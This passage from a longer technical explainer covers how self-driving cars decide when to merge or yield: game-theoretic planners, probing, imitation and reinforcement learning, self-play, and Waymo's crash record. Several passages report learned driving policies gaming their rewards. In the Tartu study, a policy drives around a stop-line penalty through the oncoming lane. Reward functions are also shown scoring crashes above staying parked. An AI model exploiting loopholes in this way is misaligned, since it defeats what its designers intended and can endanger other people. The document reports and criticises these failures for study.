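If the ego car waits, the driver continues and the ego car loses 4 seconds. If it goes, and the driver yields with probability p, its expected loss is 50 × (1 − p) seconds. Going is worthwhile if this is less than 4 seconds, so p must be above 92%. If going when the driver continues would lead to a crash, counted as a loss of 5,000 seconds, p would have to be above 99.92%.

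A basic leader-follower planner would have the ego car go every time. Once the ego car is moving over, the driver's penalty is 2 seconds for yielding and 50 for continuing, so the planner predicts with certainty that the driver will yield. A noisily rational model leaves some chance that the driver continues. With β at 0.1, the chance of yielding is 99%, and the ego car goes. With β at 0.05, it is 91.7%, which is just too low, so the ego car waits.

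Even this model assumes that the driver has seen the ego car. If one driver in ten hasn't noticed it, the 99% chance of yielding drops to 89%, and the ego car should wait. Sadigh describes a planner that gives up the merge if the car senses that the driver is distracted, which helps only if the car can sense this before it commits.

### When both drivers decide at once

Nobody assigns the roles of leader and follower on a real road, so planners can instead treat the interaction as a simultaneous game and look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. The merging game has two obvious equilibria: the ego car goes and the driver yields, or the ego car waits and the driver continues. Both will go if each side expects the equilibrium that favours itself, and both will yield if each expects the one that favours the other side.

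There is also an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. The ego car goes 6% of the time and the driver yields 88% of the time. They both go in fewer than 1% of encounters, but they both yield in 83%. So a planner can reach an equilibrium and still waste a lot of time.

*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Kataria, Yan and Liu, 2026) simulated two cars playing a simultaneous game at an intersection. When both started from rest, both yielded, which avoided a collision but did not settle who should cross first. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls this outcome the mutual yielding equilibrium. In the 2026 simulations, starting one car at 0.4 metres per second was enough to establish an order.

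In the leader-follower version, the leader went first, which settled the order even when both cars started from rest. A leader could still yield if the predicted risk of collision was high enough. When Kataria and colleagues made both cars leaders, one of them yielded. But both cars ran software with the same list of goals, and a human driver who expects to go first may not yield.

Computing time depends mostly on how many cars and actions the planner considers. With five possible accelerations per car, there are 25 combinations for two cars and 3,125 for five. Kataria and colleagues considered two cars and plans of 1.5 seconds in which each car's acceleration stayed constant. On a laptop, 95% of decisions took less than 6.6 millionths of a second. A planner that can vary the steering and acceleration throughout the plan has far more to calculate, because it must find the driver's best response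 to each plan it tries. Sadigh's team therefore solved the leader-follower game only approximately.

### Asking with a small move

The ego car can often find out whether a driver will yield by making a small, reversible move, which engineers call probing. In the merging game, the ego car could drift towards the lane marking and watch how the driver responds. Suppose it loses 1 second in total if the driver makes room, which happens with probability p, and 6 seconds if the driver doesn't and it has to drop back. The expected loss is 6 − 5p seconds, which is less than the 4 seconds for waiting if p is above 40%. Going at once is better than probing only if p is above 98%. Probing therefore makes the merge worth attempting with many drivers who are too unpredictable for the ego car to go at once.

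*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) extended the leader-follower planner so that the car could act to learn about other drivers. The car inched forward at an intersection to see whether it could go. It learned about drivers' style and attention significantly better than by passive observation, and it drove more efficiently.

A self-driving car sometimes learns almost nothing about a driver by watching them. A driver stuck behind the car travels at its speed, whether or not they want to go faster. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a passive planner therefore assumed that the driver was happy with that speed, while the probing planner acted to test whether the driver wanted to go faster.

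### Two planners from 2026

*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, February 2026) presents a planner that combines probing with a limit on risk. The planner assigns probabilities to whether a driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and to how the driver will carry out that intention. One term in its objective favours motions that reduce the expected entropy of these probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. For example, the entropy is 1.10 when the three intentions are equally likely and 0.39 when their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. (The published formula has a minus sign that would reward uncertainty, but this is presumably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.) A second term favours motions that experts or past data suggest are safe and cooperative.

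To limit risk, the software simulates 100 futures for each kind of behaviour and averages the cost of the worst five, which is the conditional value at risk. This average must stay below a set threshold. Chakravarty and colleagues compared their planner with three others, with 500 runs per planner in each scenario:

| Planner | Merges completed | Time to merge | Crossings completed | Time to cross |
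|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes without a risk limit (AP-IH) | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |
| Limits risk without probing (CC-MPC) | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
| Probes and predicts several outcomes (AP-MP) | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
| New planner | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |

AP-IH is the 2023 probing method. The new planner merged in less than half the time any other planner took, partly because it accepted smaller gaps, averaging 7.6 metres compared with 8.1 to 9.8 for the others.

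The test favoured probing because the simulated drivers reacted predictably to it. Real drivers may not notice a probe, or may respond to it differently each time. Even in simulation, the planner had trouble in dense, fast traffic, where it had few chances to probe. It sometimes misjudged an aggressive driver, committed to the merge and crashed.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, later made the safety margin depend on how much the planner had learned. They describe a driver by a single number that runs from cooperative to aggressive, and define clarity as

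β = 1 ÷ (1 + variance)

where the variance measures the planner's uncertainty about that number. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the noisily rational model.) The objective penalises poor progress, strong control inputs and low clarity. When the variance falls from 1 to 0.5, clarity rises by 0.17, but when it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, clarity rises by only 0.08. The reward for probing therefore shrinks as the planner learns, and the car gradually turns to completing the manoeuvre.

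The planner also requires the average safety margin in the worst 5% of outcomes to stay above

h_safe + κ × variance

where h_safe is a fixed minimum and κ sets how much extra margin the planner needs when it is uncertain. If κ is 1 metre, the extra margin shrinks from 1 metre to 20 centimetres as the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. The planner can break this limit, but it pays a penalty for doing so.

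Wang and colleagues compared five planners, again with 500 runs each per scenario:

| Planner | Merge: success, collisions | Merge: time | Intersection: success, collisions | Intersection: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits risk without probing (RA-MPPI) | 85.6%, 3.2% | 6.06 s | 82.6%, 3.8% | 7.80 s |
| Probes with fixed safety limits (AIG-MPC) | 86.6%, 3.0% | 5.72 s | 84.4%, 3.2% | 7.14 s |
| Probes and allows for a safety filter (ID-SMPC) | 91.4%, 1.6% | 5.73 s | 90.4%, 1.6% | 8.65 s |
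| Probes by sampling many plans (D-MPPI) | 92.6%, 1.4% | 5.50 s | 91.6%, 1.6% | 6.48 s |
| New planner | 94.6%, 1.2% | 5.97 s | 93.2%, 1.4% | 7.45 s |

AIG-MPC is based on the 2018 planner that inched forward. The new planner clearly did better than RA-MPPI, which doesn't probe. Its advantage over D-MPPI is doubtful, since it had only one fewer collision per 500 runs in each scenario and was about a second slower at the intersection. D-MPPI also ran with the settings from its original paper, while the researchers tuned the other three existing planners for the test. They didn't include the February planner in the comparison.

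They also removed parts of the new planner to see what each contributed, using 2,880 runs in total. The full planner took 5.63 seconds on average and collided in 0.9% of runs. A version with a fixed risk limit took 7.92 seconds and collided in 0.5%. Relaxing the limit as clarity improved saved 2.3 seconds but nearly doubled the collision rate. A version that ignored uncertainty was the fastest, at 5.01 seconds, but collided in 5.6% of runs.

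The simulations involved only one other driver, whose character did not change during the encounter. The planner's solver was also slower than the 0.1-second simulation step, averaging 0.32 seconds for merges and 0.65 seconds at the intersection.

### Drivers who take advantage

If a self-driving car always yields, drivers have no reason to yield to it. In the merging game, a driver who is sure that the ego car will wait loses 3 seconds by yielding and nothing by continuing. In an online experiment with a simplified driving task, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that people took the right of way from self-driving cars. A car that adapted its driving to punish these drivers significantly reduced repeat offences.

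Some evidence suggests that drivers behave similarly on real roads. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, examined recordings made by Waymo's cars. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. In cases with similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

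Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the car's caution, while others trust its smooth braking and so see less risk. The recordings don't show which explanation is right, or whether a driver had recognised the car as self-driving. Gaps below 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo car (9.1% of cases, compared with 14.4%). In 91% of cases the Waymo car was not closing in on the car that cut in, which makes a short gap less dangerous.

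The measurements also raise doubts, because the reported median for the smallest gap during the lane change, 12.10 metres, is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry. In any one lane change, the smallest gap can't be larger than the gap at entry. The two-metre difference is therefore only tentative evidence of exploitation.

A self-driving car may not need to be very assertive to get human drivers to yield. In the merging game, a driver does better by yielding if the chance that the car will go is above 6%. Such deterrence works only if drivers know roughly how often the car goes and care about a conflict as much as the values in the table imply. Punishing a driver by deliberately delaying them is harder to defend, because it can also delay or endanger others who did nothing wrong.

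### Influencing people without their consent

Drivers influence one another without permission whenever they merge, and busy roads could hardly work otherwise. This is a good reason to let a self-driving car do the same, provided it signals that it needs a little room, has a lawful reason to be there and drops back if the other driver refuses. The car should still consider the other driver's inconvenience. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) adds a term for this to the car's planning objective, measured against how the driver would have done undisturbed. In its simulations, a car without this term merged into a small gap and made the driver brake, while a car that weighted it heavily left enough room for the driver to keep a steady speed.

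In the merging game, merging saves the ego car 4 seconds and delays a cooperative driver by 2. If the planner weighs the driver's time and its own passengers' time equally, it should merge when it is confident that the driver will yield. If it gives the driver's time more than twice the weight of its passengers' time, it should wait. Someone has to choose that weight without the other driver's input.

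Some methods in this research go well beyond asking other drivers for room. In the 2023 probing study, the ego car identified drivers who wanted to exceed a set speed, 23 metres per second in the example, and then braked in front of them to make them change lanes. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues proposed several ways to keep people from learning to ignore a car, one of which was to leave them unsure whether it was trying to avoid a collision. Such a car would make people yield by frightening them, which is difficult to justify on a public road. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may also make them drive more aggressively, and other road users would then be worse off too.

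## Driving policies learned from data and simulation

In the planners described so far, engineers set the level of caution directly, through a gap, a risk limit or a cost function. A learned driving policy is usually a neural network that takes in the scene and outputs a movement, with no explicit gap rule. Its caution depends on how engineers trained it. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy recorded drivers. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, almost always in simulation.

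### Copying human drivers

Training adjusts an imitator until its output matches what recorded drivers did in similar situations. If most of them turned left in front of a car that was five seconds away, the imitator will too. It also copies their faults. Many drivers in Waymo's recordings followed more closely than a common safety rule allows, so a network trained on all of them will sometimes do the same. Crashes are very rare in recordings, so training treats a risky gap that didn't lead to one as good driving.

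The way training penalises errors can make a policy more cautious than the drivers it imitates. Suppose 30% of recorded drivers stopped in a situation and 70% drove on. If training penalises errors equally in both directions, the policy learns the median response and drives on. *Beyond Planning* (2026) weights the errors unequally when the car may need to brake, so that its policy stops once the probability that a human driver would stop exceeds 20%. This amounts to treating a missed stop as four times as bad as a needless one.

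*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) explains that training reduces an imitating policy's errors only in situations the expert visited, but on the road its own errors take it into other situations and can compound. At 15 metres per second, a car whose heading is off by one degree is half a metre off course after two seconds. Good drivers rarely drift that far, so the network has few examples of how to steer back. Engineers can add some by disturbing the car during recording and keeping the recovery in the training data.

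Training a driving policy for longer on the same recordings can make it less safe. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it in simulated versions of recorded drives. Longer imitation training gave the lowest error on recordings among comparable versions but added the most at-fault failures. The final policy still had trouble with other traffic in left turns, where nine of its ten at-fault front collisions were with crossing or oncoming vehicles. Those vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake for the ego car, so real drivers might have avoided some of these collisions.

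### Why an imitator may stay stopped

A driving policy trained to imitate human drivers may stop and then fail to start again. Suppose a recorded car waits 30 seconds at a red light, and the data contain ten samples a second. The driver stays still in 299 of the 300 samples and starts moving in one. A network that learns to stay still whenever its speed is zero is right on 99.7% of these samples without using the color of the light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) named this the inertia problem and found that it causes excessive stopping and difficulty restarting.

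Causal confusion occurs when a network links an action to something that merely accompanies it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse for this reason. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to train the network to predict the car's speed as well, so that it has to learn from the scene how fast it should be going. *Beyond Planning* gives extra weight to the moments when a driver stops or sets off.

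A car that stops for an oncoming driver may stay stopped after that driver has gone. This delay is unrelated to risk, and better predictions of other drivers would not reduce it.

### Rewards and penalties

In reinforcement learning, caution depends on how large the penalty for a crash is compared with the reward for progress. Suppose the ego car can go now for a reward of 1 or stay where it is for nothing, and a crash has a penalty of C. If the probability of a crash is p, going is worth

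(1 − p) × 1 − p × C

on average. This is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + C).

In traffic, waiting usually postpones the reward instead of losing it. Training methods value later rewards slightly less than immediate ones, so suppose that the reward is still worth 0.99 after waiting for the next gap. Going now then pays only if p is below 0.01/(1 + C):

| Crash penalty C | Go if waiting earns nothing and p is below | Go if waiting earns 0.99 and p is below |
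|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.001% |

The discount on later rewards affects a driving policy's caution as much as the crash penalty does. If an engineer doubles the value of time, the policy accepts twice the crash risk.

Researchers have often set reward values badly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined nine published reward functions, and seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway through a drive than to leaving the car parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the paper estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would and still be acceptable.

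For a policy to crash as rarely as people do, the collision penalty C has to be very large. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a US average of 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and earns a reward of 1, a policy that crashes that often breaks even when C is about 80,000. But a policy crashes constantly early in training, and with such a large penalty it may learn never to move. *Reward (Mis)design* suggests starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), designers choose the basic collision penalty by hand, and existing safety standards don't define safety in a way that would help them. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed of impact.

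### Misjudging rare crashes

A policy has to estimate the crash probability p from practice, and small errors matter because the crash penalty C multiplies them. If C is 999, underestimating p by 0.1 percentage points raises the estimated value of going by 1, which is the whole reward.

If waiting earns no reward, the cutoff is a 0.1% chance of a crash, so the policy should reject a gap that leads to a crash 0.2% of the time. But if the policy tries that gap 1,000 times during training, there is a 14% chance that no crash happens and the gap looks safe. The policy should accept a gap that leads to a crash only 0.05% of the time, but there is a 9% chance of two or more crashes in 1,000 tries, which would make the gap look too dangerous.

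Needless caution can last longer than recklessness. A policy that keeps taking a dangerous gap will eventually crash in simulation and learn from it, while one that avoids a safe gap collects no further evidence about it. (A neural network also learns from similar gaps, which reduces both errors.)

More training in a simulator can't correct the simulator's errors. If simulated drivers brake in time in 99.95% of cases but real drivers do so in only 99.8%, the policy will learn to take gaps it should reject.

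### Practising against copies

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulation and learn from what happens to them. Early in training, the cars crash into one another. When two cars reach a narrow gap, they receive a penalty if both go and lose time if both wait. Over millions of encounters, the policy learns to judge from another car's movements whether to go first. Nobody has to write a model of the other drivers, and they improve as the policy does.

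In the largest published demonstration, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a team at Apple trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 road users in each scene and gave each one random weights for collisions, comfort, lane-keeping and red lights. No car could observe the others' weights or destinations. Some cars also failed to notice other vehicles at times or braked for no reason. The team discarded about 80% of the experience, mostly ordinary driving from which the policy had little left to learn, to focus training on rarer events.

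Some skills required extensive training. For example, when an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one, cars in the farthest lane merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks without training on any of them:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow policy | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
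| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax (score devised by the Gigaflow team) | 99.2 | 94.3 |

On nuPlan, the system made more progress than the next-best system (93.6 against 91.2) and was slightly better at avoiding at-fault collisions (98.4 against 97.7). It collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes. By the team's own analysis, nine of those collisions were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, and other road users caused the rest.

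Engineers can also change the reward weights after training, so they can again set the level of caution directly. With the weights set for safe driving, the cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That is several times the distance human drivers average between police-reported crashes, but every car in the test used the same policy and the same weights.

The evidence about human traffic is much weaker. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the benchmark scenes as containing human drivers, but the recordings supplied only the starting positions and, on Waymax, the paths. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the other cars' speeds. The team tested the policy only in simulation and leaves claims about real roads for later.

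### Habits that people don't share

A policy trained by self-play may drive badly among people even if it drives well among copies of itself. A strong chess move is strong against any opponent, but a driver also needs to follow the same conventions as other drivers. For example, if every copy gave way to traffic from the left, there would be no collisions in training, and nothing would push the policy towards the rule that people follow.

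Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found this problem when they adapted the Gigaflow approach to a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. They tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car gave way in only one case. The reward had no term for yielding at stop lines, and the cars could avoid collisions without doing so.

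The policy also exploited a loophole in the simulator's red-light penalty, which applied only when a car crossed the stop line. The line covered only the car's own lane, so the car sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. At other times it pulled out to overtake, met an oncoming car, and both cars stopped and stayed there. On one set of CARLA routes the policy scored 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. Its networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on far less driving, so the result doesn't show that Gigaflow's policy has the same faults.

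One remedy is to add a little human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained an imitator on a small set of recordings. They then ran self-play with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and a further penalty whenever the policy's action probabilities differed from the imitator's. They tested the policies in 10,000 scenes where everyone else replayed recorded human movements:

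| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |

(The last column counts every collision, including those that were not the ego car's fault.)

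Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the overall success rate barely changed because the policy left the road more often. The remaining collisions were milder. With pure self-play, 23% of at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% when the policy followed a model that imitated human drivers.

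The safer policy took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, while the pure self-play policy took 3.8 seconds by driving very fast and through narrow gaps. Some of that speed depended on risks that people would not take. In 200 especially difficult scenes, even the policies that used human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. The replayed drivers couldn't respond to the ego car, so the test measures whether a policy fits in with human movements, but not whether it can negotiate with people.

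*SPACeR* (2025) extends self-play by keeping the policy close to a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation penalties stop a policy from exploring beyond the recorded behaviour. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on a new city's map to adapt a policy without local recordings. Self-play may not always be needed, since *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage across six tests over training a single car among other simulated traffic.

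### Learning to allow for uncertain intentions

A learned policy can also become overconfident by treating a forecast as fact. *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with a method called UAMP. A network assigns probabilities to five actions for each nearby human driver: keep speed, accelerate, slow down, change lanes to the left, or change lanes to the right. UAMP measures the uncertainty about each driver by the entropy of these probabilities, then averages over drivers, giving nearer ones more weight, to get a single number, ε.

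UAMP then changes how the policy learns the value of a situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the immediate reward to the average value of what may follow. UAMP considers every set of probabilities within a distance ε of the forecast and uses the one with the worst average:

target = reward + γ × min_Q E_Q[V(next situation)]

Here V is the learned value, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q is one of the permitted sets of probabilities. In effect, the software may move a share ε of the probability from good outcomes to the worst one.

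Suppose the next situation is worth 10 if a driver stays in lane and −20 if the driver cuts in. If the forecast gives a 1% chance of cutting in, the entropy is 0.06, and the value falls from 9.7 to 8.0. If the forecast gives a 10% chance, the entropy is 0.33, and the value falls from 7.0 to −2.8. The policy therefore learns to avoid situations where a driver's actions are hard to predict.

The formula quickly becomes very cautious. If a forecast gives one of five possible actions a 60% probability and each of the others 10%, its entropy is 1.23. Any value above 1 makes the software treat the worst outcome as certain, because no more than all of the probability can move. The method also doesn't protect against a forecast that is confident and wrong, because such a forecast has low entropy. The proof assumes that the true probabilities lie within ε of the forecast, which entropy can't guarantee.

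The team compared UAMP with a rule-based method (MVCM) and four learned ones in simulated traffic. Travel times are in simulation steps:

| Method | 2 lanes: success, time | 3 lanes: success, time | 4 lanes: success, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVCM | 100%, 38.4 | 100%, 34.7 | 100%, 25.5 |
| rMAPPO | 85%, 58.9 | 91%, 49.4 | 100%, 24.4 |
| IPPO | 100%, 41.2 | 96%, 45.4 | 100%, 23.5 |
| P-DRL | 94%, 53.3 | 98%, 38.2 | 98%, 24.2 |
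| MAPPO-PIS | 91%, 62.5 | 96%, 55.2 | 100%, 27.8 |
| UAMP | 100%, 38.4 | 100%, 31.6 | 100%, 21.3 |

UAMP was as fast as or faster than every other method, never failed and drove more smoothly. The researchers also tested what the forecasts and the worst-case step each contributed. Forecasts alone made the cars faster, but fewer of them arrived successfully and the ride was rougher. Adding the worst-case step kept most of that gain in speed and reduced collisions. However, the rule-based method never failed either, so the clear safety gain is only over other learned policies. (The paper's text also says that every method succeeded every time on two lanes, which contradicts its table.)

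UAMP was the slowest method in a separate test with mostly aggressive drivers, who were the hardest to predict. It took 20.9 steps, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based method and 18.2 for rMAPPO. All the human drivers were simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model, and their styles differed only in randomness and standstill gap, so the study provides little evidence of how UAMP would handle real people.

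### What developers have disclosed

Waymo and the truck developer PlusAI both say they add a separate check to a learned policy. In December 2025, Waymo described a large "foundation model" that engineers can train as a whole, from sensor data to trajectory. They adapt it into three large models, one to drive, one to simulate traffic and a critic to evaluate the driving, and train smaller versions to imitate each one. They train the driving model in the simulator by reinforcement learning, using feedback from the critic. The critic also flags poor driving on real trips, and engineers turn those cases into new training examples.

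According to Waymo's August 2026 account, the layer that checks trajectories on the road also uses AI, including reinforcement learning, to test each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. PlusAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its trucks. A planner trained by self-play proposes several trajectories, and a layer called Guardrails checks them against collision and other basic constraints before the truck follows one.

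Waymo has argued against relying on a single end-to-end network. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its rivals use such networks, but there is independent evidence for the concern.

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tested driving models that reason about a scene before choosing a path, using pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for one obstacle. The planned path ran into the obstacle in 58% of scenes at familiar sites and 65% at new ones, and the failure got worse when a model could keep replanning as it approached the obstacle. A model can therefore detect a hazard without braking for it, so a sensible description of the scene is not evidence of a safe plan.

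### What nobody can inspect or guarantee

Engineers can't tell from a network's millions of parameters how large a gap in oncoming traffic it needs before it will turn. They can measure this gap by running the same left turn with the oncoming car at different distances, but the result may change with the weather, the type of vehicle or a detail they didn't think to vary. Policies trained by self-play are especially hard to check this way, because testing one with copies of itself can hide its dependence on their cooperation.

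A separate checking layer simplifies the problem because it judges only one proposed path at a time. It can guarantee that the path respects a stated limit, such as a maximum braking rate, but like any safety filter, it can rule out collisions only if other drivers stay within assumed limits.

The check may also share blind spots with the policy. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but says that the foundation model produces some of the signals used to validate trajectories. The driving policy, simulator and critic also come from that model. If it wrongly predicts how a certain kind of human driver behaves, the car may plan badly, the simulator may fail to reproduce the danger, and the critic may not flag it. Neither of Waymo's accounts reports how often the layer catches or misses bad plans.

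A safety layer that only rejects dangerous paths can't correct a car that waits too long. A stopped car passes every collision check, so developers have to measure delay separately to detect needless caution.

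## What robotaxis show about caution and assertiveness

Waymo's robotaxis used to have a reputation for excessive caution. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how they gave way to anyone who reached a stop sign at the same moment and reliably let other drivers in. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger in San Francisco, avoided taking them downtown. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

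### Stuck cars and blocked streets

Better prediction would not have shortened that wait. The planner can correctly predict that a parked car will stay where it is, but the only way past may be across a double yellow line. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the rule against crossing the line can conflict with the rule against obstructing traffic. A car that always obeys the first rule sometimes has to break the second and hold up the traffic behind it.

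Robotaxis can also stall when traffic signals fail. Paoletto notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a blackout in San Francisco. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the company had to take cars off the road. At a dark signal, human drivers decide who goes first by waving or edging forward. A few may hesitate too long, but others usually get around them. Robotaxis run the same software, so if one hesitates, others nearby probably will too.

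Official figures mostly omit these delays. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. If a robotaxi blocks a street for ten minutes without hitting anything, the company has no crash to report. Researchers can therefore use the federal data to estimate how often robotaxis crash, but not how much they delay their passengers or other drivers.

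### Waymo's change of style in 2025

Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive become disruptive. The cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would.

Jeffries now takes Waymos downtown and thinks they manoeuvre at least as well as Uber drivers. She also says they sometimes pass closer to another car than a person would. Other people told Bindley about behaviour they liked less:

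- In September 2025, police in San Bruno watched a Waymo make a U-turn at a sign that forbade it. They pulled the car over but couldn't issue a ticket, because California law did not yet let them cite a car without a driver.
- A driver saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone change lanes.
- A pedestrian said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it.
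- A resident had heard from a friend about a car that rolled through a stop. Waymo says that its cars are designed to stop fully.

Bindley also describes a car at a four-way stop that set off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, and then changed lanes without signalling.

These accounts support Ludwick's statement that the cars became more assertive, but they don't show how much time the change saved or how often the cars broke rules. Ludwick declined to discuss individual incidents. The double yellow line is the only case in which Waymo confirmed it had intended the behaviour. The illegal U-turn could have been an assertive choice, or the software could have failed to detect the sign.

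### Fifty million driverless miles

The most detailed independent comparison of robotaxi and human crashes comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers Waymo's driverless cars in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers first had to correct for a difference in reporting. Companies had to report any physical contact for most of this period, while US drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a person was driving, events that weren't crashes, such as a parking gate's arm striking a car, and two incidents with no usable description.

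For each of the remaining 736 incidents, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of damaged sensors, which can make a minor bump expensive, and always counted a crash if an airbag had deployed. They judged 80 of the crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

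These judgements are subjective, but the researchers could check them against police involvement, which the federal data recorded in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable and only 16% of those they rejected. Including the "maybe" cases makes the results less favourable to Waymo.

The comparison leaves out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Rates are crashes per million miles:

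| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

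The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Human drivers drove most of their miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where they crash more, but this hardly affects the result. If they had split their miles among the cities as Waymo did, their crash rate would have been about 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67% lower.

Waymo's crash rate was similar in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so most of the difference among those cities comes from the human crash rates. Some of the variation in human rates may be due to how the study measured them. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may raise the human rate in Phoenix. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. If people crash more often per mile in the dense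 city than in its suburbs, the study underestimates Waymo's advantage there. Two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion.

Waymo's cars were involved in 14 crashes with known injuries, or 0.28 per million miles, which is 81% lower than the rate of 1.49 for human drivers. Another seven Waymo crashes had an unknown level of injury. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's rate would be about 72% lower.

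Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because its cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo car. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes also happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The comparison doesn't adjust for speed limits because there was no mileage data for each one.

No Waymo crash in the study was fatal, but that isn't strong evidence about fatal crashes. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so we would expect only about one if humans had driven Waymo's distance.

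### Do cautious cars get hit from behind?

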